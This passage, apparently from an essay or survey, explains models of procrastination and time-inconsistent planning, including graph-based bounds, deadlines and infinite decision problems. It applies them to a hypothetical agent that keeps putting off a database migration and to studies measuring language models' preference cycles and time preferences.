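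The run test is whether the whole run was worse by the agent's own standard, but an agent with present bias weighs the same work differently from day to day. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, address this by imagining a moment before the task begins, when the agent has nothing to decide and weighs all later days equally. By this "long-run" standard, the 30 days of waiting clearly left the agent worse off. They also consider a stricter test, under which one course of action is better only if the agent prefers it at every moment, but reject it as too demanding because the agent's preference for delay on a single day could override its preferences on all the other days.

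### When an agent knows about its bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare agents with the same present bias but different beliefs about it. In their first example, a person must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the person would lose 3 points by missing the first, 5 by missing the second, 8 by missing the third and 13 by missing the fourth. The report is worth the same whenever it is finished, and β is 0.5.

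Someone without present bias writes the report in week 1 and misses the worst film. A naive person compares losing 3 points now with half of 5 points next week, which is 2.5, and waits. The same comparison favours waiting in week 2 (5 against 4) and week 3 (8 against 6.5), so the naive person writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film. A sophisticated person reasons backwards. They know they would wait in week 3, because 8 is more than half of 13. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the best film, which feels like losing 6.5 points, while writing the report that week loses only 5. Knowing they will write it in week 2, they can safely wait in week 1.

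Similar reasoning helps the database agent. Suppose day 31 is the last day on which it can migrate, and it acts whenever it is indifferent, as O'Donoghue and Rabin assume. Waiting *m* days feels like *m* + 11 points, so the agent will wait at most eight days. Counting back from day 31, it would migrate on day 22, day 13 or day 4 if it had not already done so. On day 1 it therefore expects to wait until day 4, and it migrates then. Its total is 13 points, compared with 40 for the naive agent and 10 for an agent without present bias.

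Sophistication makes matters worse when the reward is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin keep the same films and numbers, but the person now has a single ticket to use on one of the four Saturdays:

| Type of person | Writes the report in | Sees a film in |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| Naive | Week 4 | Week 3 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | Week 1 |

The naive person plans to wait for the best film but gives in during week 3, when 8 points now beats half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this, and so knows that they would also give in during week 2, when 5 points now beats half of 8. That leaves them comparing 3 points in week 1 with half of 5, so they see the worst film of the four. The naive person's false belief that they would wait for the best film helped them, because it gave them a reason to skip the two worst ones.

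A sophisticated person can also act too early on an unpleasant task. In a third example, the best day to write a paper is Saturday, but the person knows that on Saturday they would put it off until Sunday, so they write it on Friday, although the paper will be worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that, for a task done once, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. If the cost is immediate, the sophisticated agent also never does worse by the long-run standard. If the reward is immediate, a very small bias can severely harm a sophisticated agent but not a naive one.

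### Tasks as paths through a graph

Most projects take more than one decision. Kleinberg and Oren represent a project as a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a state of progress, and each arrow is an action with a cost. The agent begins at a start node and has to reach a goal node. The arrows never lead back to an earlier state, so every path ends.

At each node, the agent takes four steps:

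1. It lists every path from there to the goal.
2. It adds up the costs along each path, counting the first action in full and multiplying all later ones by β.
3. It picks the path with the lowest biased cost and takes only the first action on it.
4. At the next node it repeats the calculation, so an action that was "later" may now be "first".

In Kleinberg and Oren's first example, β is 0.5 and the agent has three paths to the goal:

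| Path | Costs in order | True total | Biased cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through *a* and *b* | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Through *c* and *d* | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Through *c* and *e* | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent chooses the second path and moves to *c*. From there, the rest of that path has a biased cost of 8 + 4 = 12, while going through *e* has a biased cost of 2 + 8 = 10. The agent therefore switches to the path through *e*, which has a total cost of 26, the highest of the three. It had not planned to take this path when it set out.

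Akerlof's package example can also be drawn as a graph. Each day of waiting is a node with two arrows, one to the next day and one straight to the goal. This shape is called a fan because an arrow from every day meets at the goal.

### How large the excess can grow

In Akerlof's case the total grows by the same amount with each day of delay. Kleinberg and Oren show that it can grow exponentially if the task becomes harder over time. Suppose waiting takes no effort, but the effort needed to finish starts at 1 point and rises by half at every step. An agent with a *b* of 2 compares the effort of finishing now with half the effort of finishing at the next step. Because the next step's effort is 1.5 times as large, waiting always seems to require 25 per cent less effort. After 20 steps, finishing takes about 3,300 points of effort, and after 30 steps about 190,000. The agent would also keep waiting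 with any other growth factor below *b*.

Kleinberg and Oren also prove that in any sufficiently large graph where the excess is exponential in the number of nodes, a fixed share of the nodes must form a fan, once you ignore the direction of the arrows and merge groups of connected nodes. The proof relies on the fact that the agent never moves to a node where the least effort needed to finish is more than *b* times what it is at the present node. To reach a very bad position, the agent must therefore pass through many levels of difficulty, and on each level it leaves behind an easier route to the goal. These routes make up the fan.

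*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) turned this into an exact limit. If a graph contains no fan with *k* nodes in its chain, the agent's total cost is at most *b*^(*k* − 2) times the minimum. For example, if *b* is 2 and the graph has no fan with five nodes in its chain, the limit is eight times the minimum.

Two further results limit the excess in tasks where neither delay nor a poor choice can raise the least effort needed to finish above what it was at the start. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) shows that the excess in such tasks grows at most in proportion to the number of days. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies tasks that consist of collecting items, such as reading enough books to cover a list of topics, where the agent always takes the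 item in its current plan that needs the least effort. An agent that takes *k* items spends at most *k* times the minimum effort for the task. The items it still lacks from the best original plan would always complete the task, so it never has reason to spend more effort on one item than that whole plan required. These limits would not apply to a database migration if, for example, other teams kept building new software on the old system while the agent waited.

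In the models so far, the bias is the same every day, so the agent either acts at once or waits until the end. Gravin and colleagues let the bias vary at random. In one example, a student's homework costs 1 point on the first day and the cost doubles daily. Each day there is a one-third chance that the student has no bias and a two-thirds chance that present costs count triple. The student does the homework on the first unbiased day, so about 70 per cent of students finish within three days. The average cost still grows exponentially with the number of days, reaching about 8,400 points with a 30-day deadline, because the few students who have a long run of biased days face such high costs. Gravin and colleagues show that, for every distribution of the bias, the worst case is one where delay is free and the cost of finishing rises.

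How an agent breaks ties can also change how much effort it spends. In *Inconsistent Planning*, Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021) give the example of Bob, who has to write reviews by Friday. Writing them takes 6 points of effort, each day of distraction adds 3, and β is 0.5. Each day before Friday, writing the reviews feels like 6 points and waiting feels like 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. Bob spends 6 points in total if he breaks ties by working, 18 if he breaks them by waiting, and about 8.8 on average if he tosses a coin. They also prove that a graph can contain exponentially many routes that the same agent might follow depending on how it breaks ties, each with a different total effort. In such a graph, an agent's discount function alone doesn't determine how much extra effort it will spend.

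### Giving up partway, and removing options

So far the agent has had to reach the goal. Kleinberg and Oren then place a reward there and let the agent quit at any node. It quits when the remaining effort, with everything after the next step multiplied by β, exceeds β times the reward. Suppose a project has two stages, which take 1 and 4 points of effort, and finishing brings a reward of 7 points. With β = 0.5, the agent starts because it counts the effort as 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward as 3.5. After the first stage, it quits because the second stage is now immediate and counts as 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5. The agent ends up 1 point behind, when finishing would have left it 2 points ahead, even though each choice was best according to its weights at the time.

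This kind of abandonment comes from the timing of the costs, so dividing the work differently can prevent it. Kleinberg and Oren calculate the best division for a population of agents whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a task costs 75 points in one piece and brings a reward of 100, only the quarter of agents with a β of at least 0.75 complete it. If the designer splits it into steps of 25 and then 50, half complete it. In general, the best division into *k* steps raises the completion rate from 1 − *c*/*r* to (1 − *c*/*r*)^(1/*k*), where *c* is the total cost and *r* the reward. Every agent that does the first step of this division also does the rest, so no agent wastes work.

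A designer can also take options away. Kleinberg and Oren imagine a three-week course with two projects. A week takes 1 point of effort if the student does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16 points, but β is 0.5, so effort and rewards that come after the current week feel half as large. At first she plans to rest for a week and then do one project in each of the other two. In week 2, doing one project now and one later feels like 4 + 2 = 6 points of effort, while resting now and doing both later feels like 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she rests again. In week 3 she faces 9 points of effort for a reward that feels like 8, and she drops the course.

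If the teacher requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student can't end up with two projects left and one week to do them. She then does one project in each of the last two weeks and finishes, with a total effort of 9 points for a reward of 16. An agent without present bias could never gain from losing an option in this way, because it would ignore any option that left it worse off.

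Removing the wrong option can do harm, however. Kleinberg and Oren found graphs in which the agent reaches the goal only because of a path that it never completes. Suppose the reward is 24 points, β is 0.5, and a first step that takes 4 points of effort leads to a fork. One branch takes 12 points and then 2, and the other takes 6 and then 11. At the start, the whole project feels like 4 + 7 = 11 points if the agent plans to take the first branch. That is less than 12, half the reward, so the agent sets out. At the fork, the first branch feels like 13 points and the second feels like 11.5, so the agent takes the second. If only the second branch had been available, the project would have felt like 12.5 points at the start, and the agent would never have begun. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert soloist, then finds the training too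 hard but still gains from playing.

Tang and colleagues prove that finding which options to remove is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the graph grows. Finding the smallest total of intermediate rewards that would bring the agent to the goal is also NP-hard.

### What sophistication guarantees

Kleinberg and colleagues later studied sophisticated agents in the same graphs. Such an agent plans by backward induction from the goal, but it still weighs present effort *b* times as heavily as future effort. When it has to reach the goal, its total effort is at most *b* times the minimum, however large the graph is.

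The proof also works backwards from the goal. Suppose the agent uses at most *b* times the minimum effort from every node closer to the goal than its current one. It could take the first step of the path that requires the least effort. The agent counts the effort of that step *b* times over, and the rest would take at most *b* times the minimum, so the perceived effort of this option is at most *b* times the minimum total. The agent chooses the option with the least perceived effort, and the actual effort of a path never exceeds its perceived effort, so the agent also uses at most *b* times the minimum effort from its current node.

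The guarantee depends on the agent knowing its bias. If it underestimates its multiplier, the worst case is exponential again, as for a naive agent. If it overestimates the multiplier, the excess is at most its estimate. Judging by these worst cases, an agent that is unsure of its bias is safer overestimating it.

A guarantee about the worst case also doesn't mean that the sophisticated agent does better in every case. In some graphs it pays almost *b* times as much as a naive agent, because it takes an expensive route to avoid a temptation that would have done the naive agent little harm. When the aim is to collect rewards, the order reverses altogether:

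| Situation | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has to finish, minimises costs | Can pay exponentially more than the minimum | Pays at most *b* times the minimum |
| Collects rewards along the way | Gets at least 1/*b* of the maximum | May get an exponentially small share |
| May quit before the goal | Can start and then give up | Never starts and then gives up |

The second row extends the cinema ticket example. Suppose an agent can take a single reward at any time, and the reward starts at 1 point and grows by half at each of 20 steps. With a *b* of 2, a sophisticated agent knows that it would take the reward one step before the end. Knowing this, it would take the reward one step before that, and so on back to the start, so it takes 1 point immediately. A naive agent plans to wait for the final reward of about 3,300 points, but takes the reward one step early and gets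 about 2,200.

Because a sophisticated agent can predict when it would quit, a larger reward can stop it from starting. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, *b* is 2 and the first step takes 3 points of effort. The agent can then finish at once with 3 more points of effort, or put off the work with no effort and finish later with 5.

- With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would quit if it put off the work, because 5 points of immediate work feels like 10. It would therefore finish at once. The project feels like 6 + 3 = 9, so it starts.
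- With a reward of 10, it would no longer quit after putting off the work, so it would put it off. The project now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, and it doesn't start.
- With a reward of 11, it accepts even the delayed version and starts.

The smaller reward works because the agent gains nothing by delaying. If someone raised the reward from 9 to 10 to stop the agent from procrastinating, it would do no work at all.

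### A simulated agent that always plans to start next

These models were designed mainly to explain human behaviour. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested discount functions on a software agent. The agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so it couldn't be delaying to learn more. At each of 200 steps, it chose between two actions. The first always earned 4 points. The second earned nothing until the agent had chosen it six times in a row, when it earned 1,000. Always choosing the second action earned 33,000 points in total, while always choosing the first earned 792.

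The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, and the software recorded its plan at every step. At one hyperbolic setting, κ = 1.8, the agent always planned to take the small reward now, begin the long route at the next step, and follow it for six steps. It made the same plan again at the next step, so it took the small reward at every opportunity and earned 792 points. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

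The reported direction of κ's effect doesn't fit the formula printed in the study. Under that formula, a larger κ should make an agent less patient, but the simulated agent took the long route only when κ was above 1.8. The recorded plans clearly show the behaviour, but the value of κ at which it occurred isn't a reliable guide for building agents.

The agent's short search, a ten-step window that moves forward with it, does not seem to explain the changes of plan. The geometric agents searched to the same depth and never departed from the plan they had made one step earlier. With γ at 0.6 or above, they earned the full 33,000. Lamont and colleagues also tried power discounting, in which the weight on a reward falls with the agent's age when the reward arrives, not with the delay. This rule is time-consistent but makes the agent more patient as it gets older. The agent took the small reward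 for about the first 100 steps, gradually switched to the long route, and earned 15,412 without departing from a plan.

The geometric agents with γ at 0.4 or below earned 792, the same as the procrastinating agent. They weren't procrastinating, because they never planned to take the long route, and by their own weights the small reward was always the better choice. Both kinds of agent took the same actions at every step, and only the recorded plans distinguished them.

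## Preference cycles and time preferences measured in language models

Lamont and colleagues chose the discount function of their simulated agent, so they knew how it weighed the future. Developers don't specify a discount function or a ranking of outcomes for a language model, and its choices may not reflect any stable preference.

### How often choices form cycles

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders, then drew sets of three outcomes and calculated how likely the preferences were to form a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. The rate fell sharply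 as model size increased, to below 1 per cent for the largest models.

These models only had to state their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and start work on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, mostly from Quora, more capable models again had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67.

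Some of those cycles came from position bias, the tendency to pick an option because it is listed first or second. On professional work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the work tasks, and the latter is too weak to establish a trend among 13 models. They regard the full set of models as more representative, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. The cause still matters to a designer, because asking in both orders can cancel out position bias but can't remove a real cycle.

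Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk, and scored how transitive each model's preferences were, with 1 meaning no violations. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other 11 models scored between 0.957 and 1. Reasoning before answering may reduce violations. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models complied better with a set of four rationality axioms, including transitivity, when they could reason first.

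A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out the self-torturer's problem. Suppose the database agent compares migrating on each of 31 days. It prefers each day to the one before, but for any two days further apart it prefers the earlier one. Of the 4,495 possible sets of three days, only the 29 sets of consecutive days form a cycle. That is 0.6 per cent, about as low as the rate for the best models, yet the agent would put off migrating until day 31 if it compared only neighbouring days. Testing for this problem requires a series of options that each differ slightly from the last, which random sets of three will rarely include.

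### One ranking or several

Researchers often treat the remaining cycles as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this view on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

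If a model has one ranking and equal noise on every item, it should prefer the first of three ranked items to the last at least as strongly as it prefers the first to the second or the second to the third. All the models violated this rule more often than such noise could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

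Some violations of this rule are not cycles, and a single ranking can produce them if the noise is uneven. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. If A's score varies widely and the other two hardly vary, the model will choose B over C almost every time but A over C only about three times in four. But uneven noise of this kind can't produce a true cycle like the one about the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. For example, a model might use the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It would then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The researchers often predicted choices they had held back from the analysis better when they allowed several rankings, but they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist. Some of the apparent rankings are confusion about facts. For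 instance, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 American cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

An agent could cycle through the same options if it drew a new ranking at every step, but not if it used one of its rankings for the whole task. The experiment doesn't show which happens, because it consisted of separate comparisons rather than an agent's choices over the course of a task.

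### From answers to a discount curve

To measure time preference, researchers usually offer a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and raise the later reward until the choice switches. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the amount at which the model would be indifferent. If that amount is $1,500 at 12 months, money a year away has a weight of 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. A single answer can't reveal the shape of the curve, but longer delays can:

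| Curve that fits $1,500 at 12 months | Indifferent at 24 months | Indifferent at 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Geometric | $2,250 | $7,594 |

GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and a geometric one poorly, and the hyperbolic fit was better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve. Tak and colleagues found such a model in Qwen3-4B, which accepted a smaller premium for a longer delay, as if waiting made the money more attractive. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although it hardly discounted money for short delays.

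Even a clean hyperbolic curve doesn't prove that a model will reverse its plans. Time consistency depends on how an agent's discount weights change from one date to another, and Mazeika and colleagues measured them from a single date, "now". To observe a reversal, they would have had to let a model plan for a later date, then move the task to that date and offer the same choice again. Their questions were also about imaginary money, whereas the database agent puts off work. An agent could be patient about payments and still give extra weight to immediate effort.

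Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, used much smaller sums. They showed 12 models a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment of about 20 cents, and asked each model for the number of the first question where it would choose the later payment. From this they calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They then told each model to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured the change in the factor, which could be at most 0.33.

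Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o instead became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3 8B's answers to the same question varied widely. This format can't distinguish whether a fixed answer comes from a firm preference or a tendency to output the same digit. It also misses inconsistency, because it records only one switching point even if the model would have switched back later in the list.

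### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the source of such choices inside one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They also gave language models a standard 27-question test of human impatience. People typically have a hyperbolic discount rate of about 0.013 per day on this test, and the models' rates were three to eight times lower. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, compared with about $89 at a rate of 0.004, which is within the models' range.

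A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell short-term from long-term choices using these activations, and at layer 26 it was right 99.2 per cent of the time. They then turned the pattern the classifier had found into a vector and added that vector to the activations as the model answered.

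Adding the vector at layer 22 with a strength of 50, the most effective setting, raised the score for long-term answers from 0.17 to 1.39. The score is logarithmic, so this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Subtracting the vector pushed the model towards short-term answers. The same intervention had little effect at layer 26, so the layer where researchers can best read a preference isn't necessarily where they can best change it. At a strength of 60, the model's writing got worse.

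The intervention changed forced choices and the tone of the model's open-ended answers, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues didn't test it on an agent carrying out a task. Another of their experiments suggests that a time preference may not carry over into planning. They offered the model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline one to five years away, so that only the first option could pay out in time. With a deadline, the model still chose the ten-year option in about half the cases, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Without one, its preference stayed the same when they swapped the order.

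The same test, run on 29 other models, measured how often each chose the option that could meet the deadline. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, did so at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that rate by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

### Waiting for the second marshmallow

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, had agents choose repeatedly, which is closer to a real task. They adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim 1 point and end the run, or wait, and it got 2 points if it waited to the end. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight families of models, varying whether agents could see what others did, what character they played and whether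 they had to question themselves before choosing.

Across these conditions, an average of 17.6 per cent of agents claimed early. An agent in this experiment reaches its goal by waiting, which Bogdanov and colleagues call "deferring", so the experiment measures abandonment of the goal rather than deferral of it. About a third of the early claims came at the first opportunity, and those agents are better described as never having taken up the goal.

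Another model sorted the agents' explanations into seven categories. In the first six steps, impulse or craving was the most common explanation, at 42.6 per cent. In the last six, cost-benefit reasoning was the most common, at 42.4 per cent, while fatigue accounted for 19.7 per cent and impulse fell to 16 per cent. An agent near the end has little waiting left and can still gain another point, so the payoffs make a cost-benefit argument for stopping hard to defend. Bogdanov and colleagues don't think the models were really tired. They suggest that the models reproduce the way people talk about self-control, or that the task makes such explanations more natural as time passes.

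Much of the result is explained by the characters the agents played. At any given step, an agent playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming as one playing an adult, and an agent told that it craved marshmallows was also more likely to claim. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the characters, nearly every agent waited until the end. An agent that eats the marshmallow while playing an impatient child may be following its instructions well, in which case it hasn't failed by its own standard.

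Among agents that claimed early, those whose explanations contained more reasoning words were slightly more likely to contradict themselves by arguing both for waiting and for claiming. The rate was 0.43 per cent in the quarter with the fewest such words and 1.89 per cent in the quarter with the most. The correlation was only 0.04, so the amount of reasoning barely predicts whether a particular explanation contradicts itself. Part of the link may also come from the measure itself, which counts words such as "but" and "however" that people use to join opposing statements. Because the comparison leaves out agents that waited, it can't show that reasoning makes agents give up. Requiring agents to question themselves did raise the odds of claiming, but only by about 10 per cent.

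The models were older, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so the rates may not apply to the much stronger models that now do long tasks. Waiting also took no work, so an agent that can wait through 20 steps might still stop halfway through a migration that requires effort at every step.

### From an answer to conduct

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were hypothetical too, so the decisions were only statements of what a model would do, such as divert a runaway trolley.

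How well a model's stated preferences match its choices in scenarios also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a much better match when models could decline to state a weak preference. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A strong match can therefore come partly from forcing models to choose an option in the scenarios.

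Making models do the work they choose gives better evidence than asking them about money. Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter or longer version of the same task, and the models picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones. Questions about money would not have uncovered this aversion to tedium, which was stronger in more capable models. But the models couldn't choose when to do the work, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would put off tedious tasks.

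If the database agent says it would rather migrate on day 3, that is weak evidence that it will. The answer may change with the order of the options or the character in the prompt, and the agent gives it before it has any tests to run or work to avoid. A developer would learn more by giving the agent the tools and log it would have on day 3, without asking what it prefers, and counting how often it migrates over many runs.

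## Goals with no deadline

An agent could give stable answers to every question about time and money, have no cyclic preferences or present bias, and still never finish its task. This can happen when the goal has no deadline and the reward keeps improving as the agent waits.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example. At each step, an agent either waits and earns nothing, or acts. If it first acts at step *k*, it earns (*k* − 1)/*k* and nothing afterward. It earns 0.5 if it first acts at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent doesn't discount future rewards, so only the size of the reward matters.

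If the agent knows that it will run for exactly *m* steps, its best plan is to wait until step *m* and then act. With 1,000 steps, it earns 0.999. An agent with an unlimited lifetime has no last step to wait for. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) defines such an agent as one that takes whichever action is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. At every step *k*, waiting is best for all lifetimes longer than *k*, so the agent waits. It never acts and earns 0, although it could have earned a reward as close to 1 as we like.

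Preparation can go on for ever in the same way. In another of Hutter's examples, an agent that works for *s* days in a row can then take *s*² days of holiday, and only holidays earn reward. An agent with 110 days should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it instead alternated two days of work with four of holiday, it would be on holiday for only about two-thirds of the time. The best initial stretch of work gets longer as the lifetime grows, and an agent with an unlimited lifetime never stops working to take its holiday.

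The database agent was in this position when delay was free, since no number of tests was best. Forecasting its own behavior more accurately wouldn't have helped it decide when to stop. If Hutter's agent expects to choose well at the next step, waiting is worth at least the next step's reward, which is larger than the present one, so it should wait. The same is true at every later step, so an agent that always chose well would never act, and its expectation would be false. If it instead expects never to act, it should act now. But the same reasoning would lead it to act at the next step if it waited, so that expectation is false too.

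### When no option is best

The argument for waiting can be set out in four steps:

1. Acting at any step earns less than acting one step later.
2. So acting at step *k* is not the best option, whatever *k* is.
3. A rational agent takes only a best option.
4. So a rational agent doesn't act at any step.

The problem is in the third step. Waiting forever isn't a best option either, because acting at any step after the first earns more. The rule therefore forbids everything the agent could do. Any finite list of options contains at least one that no other beats, but an infinite list may not, just as there is no largest number below 1.

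The philosopher John Pollock illustrated this problem in 1983 with an example that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Ordinary wine has a best time to drink it because it improves for a while and then goes bad, but Pollock's imaginary EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. Whenever the owner opens it, waiting another day would have been better, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

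Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose in such cases. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) imagine that God lets you live for any finite time you name. They think the question of which lifespan you should choose has no answer, and that decision theory can only rank the choices, so that two years is better than one. If the value of a longer life levels off, they would also give the vague advice to pick a large number.

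*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) lets the agent settle for a good enough option when no option is best. If the possible values approach a ceiling, the agent may take any option within 1/10^*n* of it, for some large *n*. If they have no ceiling, it may take any option worth at least 10^*n*. With *n* = 2, Hutter's agent may act at any step from 100 onwards, and with *n* = 3, from step 1,000 onwards. The rule gets the agent to act, but nothing in the agent's preferences determines *n*.

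The choice of *n* matters more when the reward has no ceiling. In Hutter's example, an agent that reaches step 100 has at most 0.01 left to gain, so it loses little by stopping there. Suppose instead that a button gives the agent *t* points if it presses the button after *t* steps. Each further step adds a whole point, so whenever the agent stops, it could have gained far more by waiting longer.

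Waiting can also do harm in the meantime. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven for each day he first spends in Hell. He accepts because a day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant. God repeats the offer every evening, adding the new days in Heaven to those already owed. The man accepts each time and spends eternity in Hell.

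Pollock (2005), in *Plans And Decisions*, argues that the difficulty extends to ordinary planning, because no definition of a best plan makes finding one a sensible aim. A robot can nearly always improve its plan to deliver a document, for example by adding a stop to recharge its battery. Pollock therefore treats decision-making as an endless process in which the agent keeps improving its plans rather than searching for the best one. The agent must still carry out plans it knows it could improve.

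### What discounting repairs

AI researchers usually deal with unlimited lifetimes by discounting rewards geometrically. With a factor of 0.99, a reward at step *k* has a weight of 0.99^*k*, and both examples then have a best time to act:

| Step | Hutter's reward, discounted | Button's payment, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.490 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.814 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 0.814 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 0.593 | 30.3 |
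| 99 | 0.366 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 0.362 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 0.133 | 26.8 |

Waiting from step *k* to the next step multiplies Hutter's reward by *k*²/(*k*² − 1) and its weight by 0.99. The product of these factors is above 1 before step 10, exactly 1 at step 10 and below 1 afterwards. Steps 10 and 11 are therefore equally good, and an agent that acts when indifferent acts at step 10. For the button, the tie is between steps 99 and 100. Geometric discounting is time-consistent, so the agent does not change its plan as time passes.

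When the agent acts now depends on the discount factor, γ. Hutter's agent acts at about step 1/√(1 − γ) and presses the button at about step 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 delays the action from about step 10 to about step 100, and the button press from about step 100 to about step 10,000. As γ approaches 1, both delays grow without limit. Hutter notes that a designer must therefore fix γ in advance, and asks how to choose it.

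A designer who lowers the discount factor γ to stop an agent from waiting too long may also stop it from taking on long projects. At γ = 0.99, half the total weight falls on the first 69 steps, and 100 points due in 500 steps count for less than one point now. Hutter observes that for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

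Discounting fails if the reward grows faster than its weight shrinks. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the reward starts at 1 point and grows by 2 per cent a step. Each step of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01. That value is about 2.7 points after 100 steps and 17,000 after 1,000, so the agent again has no best time to act. At this discount factor, any steady growth above about 1.01 per cent a step has the same effect. If rewards have a ceiling, as in Hutter's treatment of geometric discounting, the problem can't arise, because the discounted value of waiting eventually falls towards zero.

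### Satan's Apple

Unlike Hutter's agent, which loses by never acting, Eve loses by acting every time in Satan's Apple, the main example that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her. She may eat any pieces she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants as much apple as possible.

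In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 a point to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. She loses 10 points if she is expelled. Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so within two minutes he has offered them all. Eve scores 0 if she takes nothing and about 0.999 if she takes ten pieces. If she takes them all, she is expelled and scores 1 − 10 = −9.

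Satan's argument for taking every piece goes as follows:

1. If Eve takes only finitely many of the other pieces, taking this one gives her more apple and no penalty.
2. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave in any case, and taking this one still gives her more apple.
3. So taking this piece is better, whatever she does about the others.
4. The same is true of every piece.
5. So she should take them all.

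Eve's problem is harder to escape than the one Hutter's agent faces. If Hutter's agent knew for certain that it would never act later, it would have a reason to act now. Eve has a reason to take a piece whatever she predicts about her later choices, so predicting them accurately doesn't help her.

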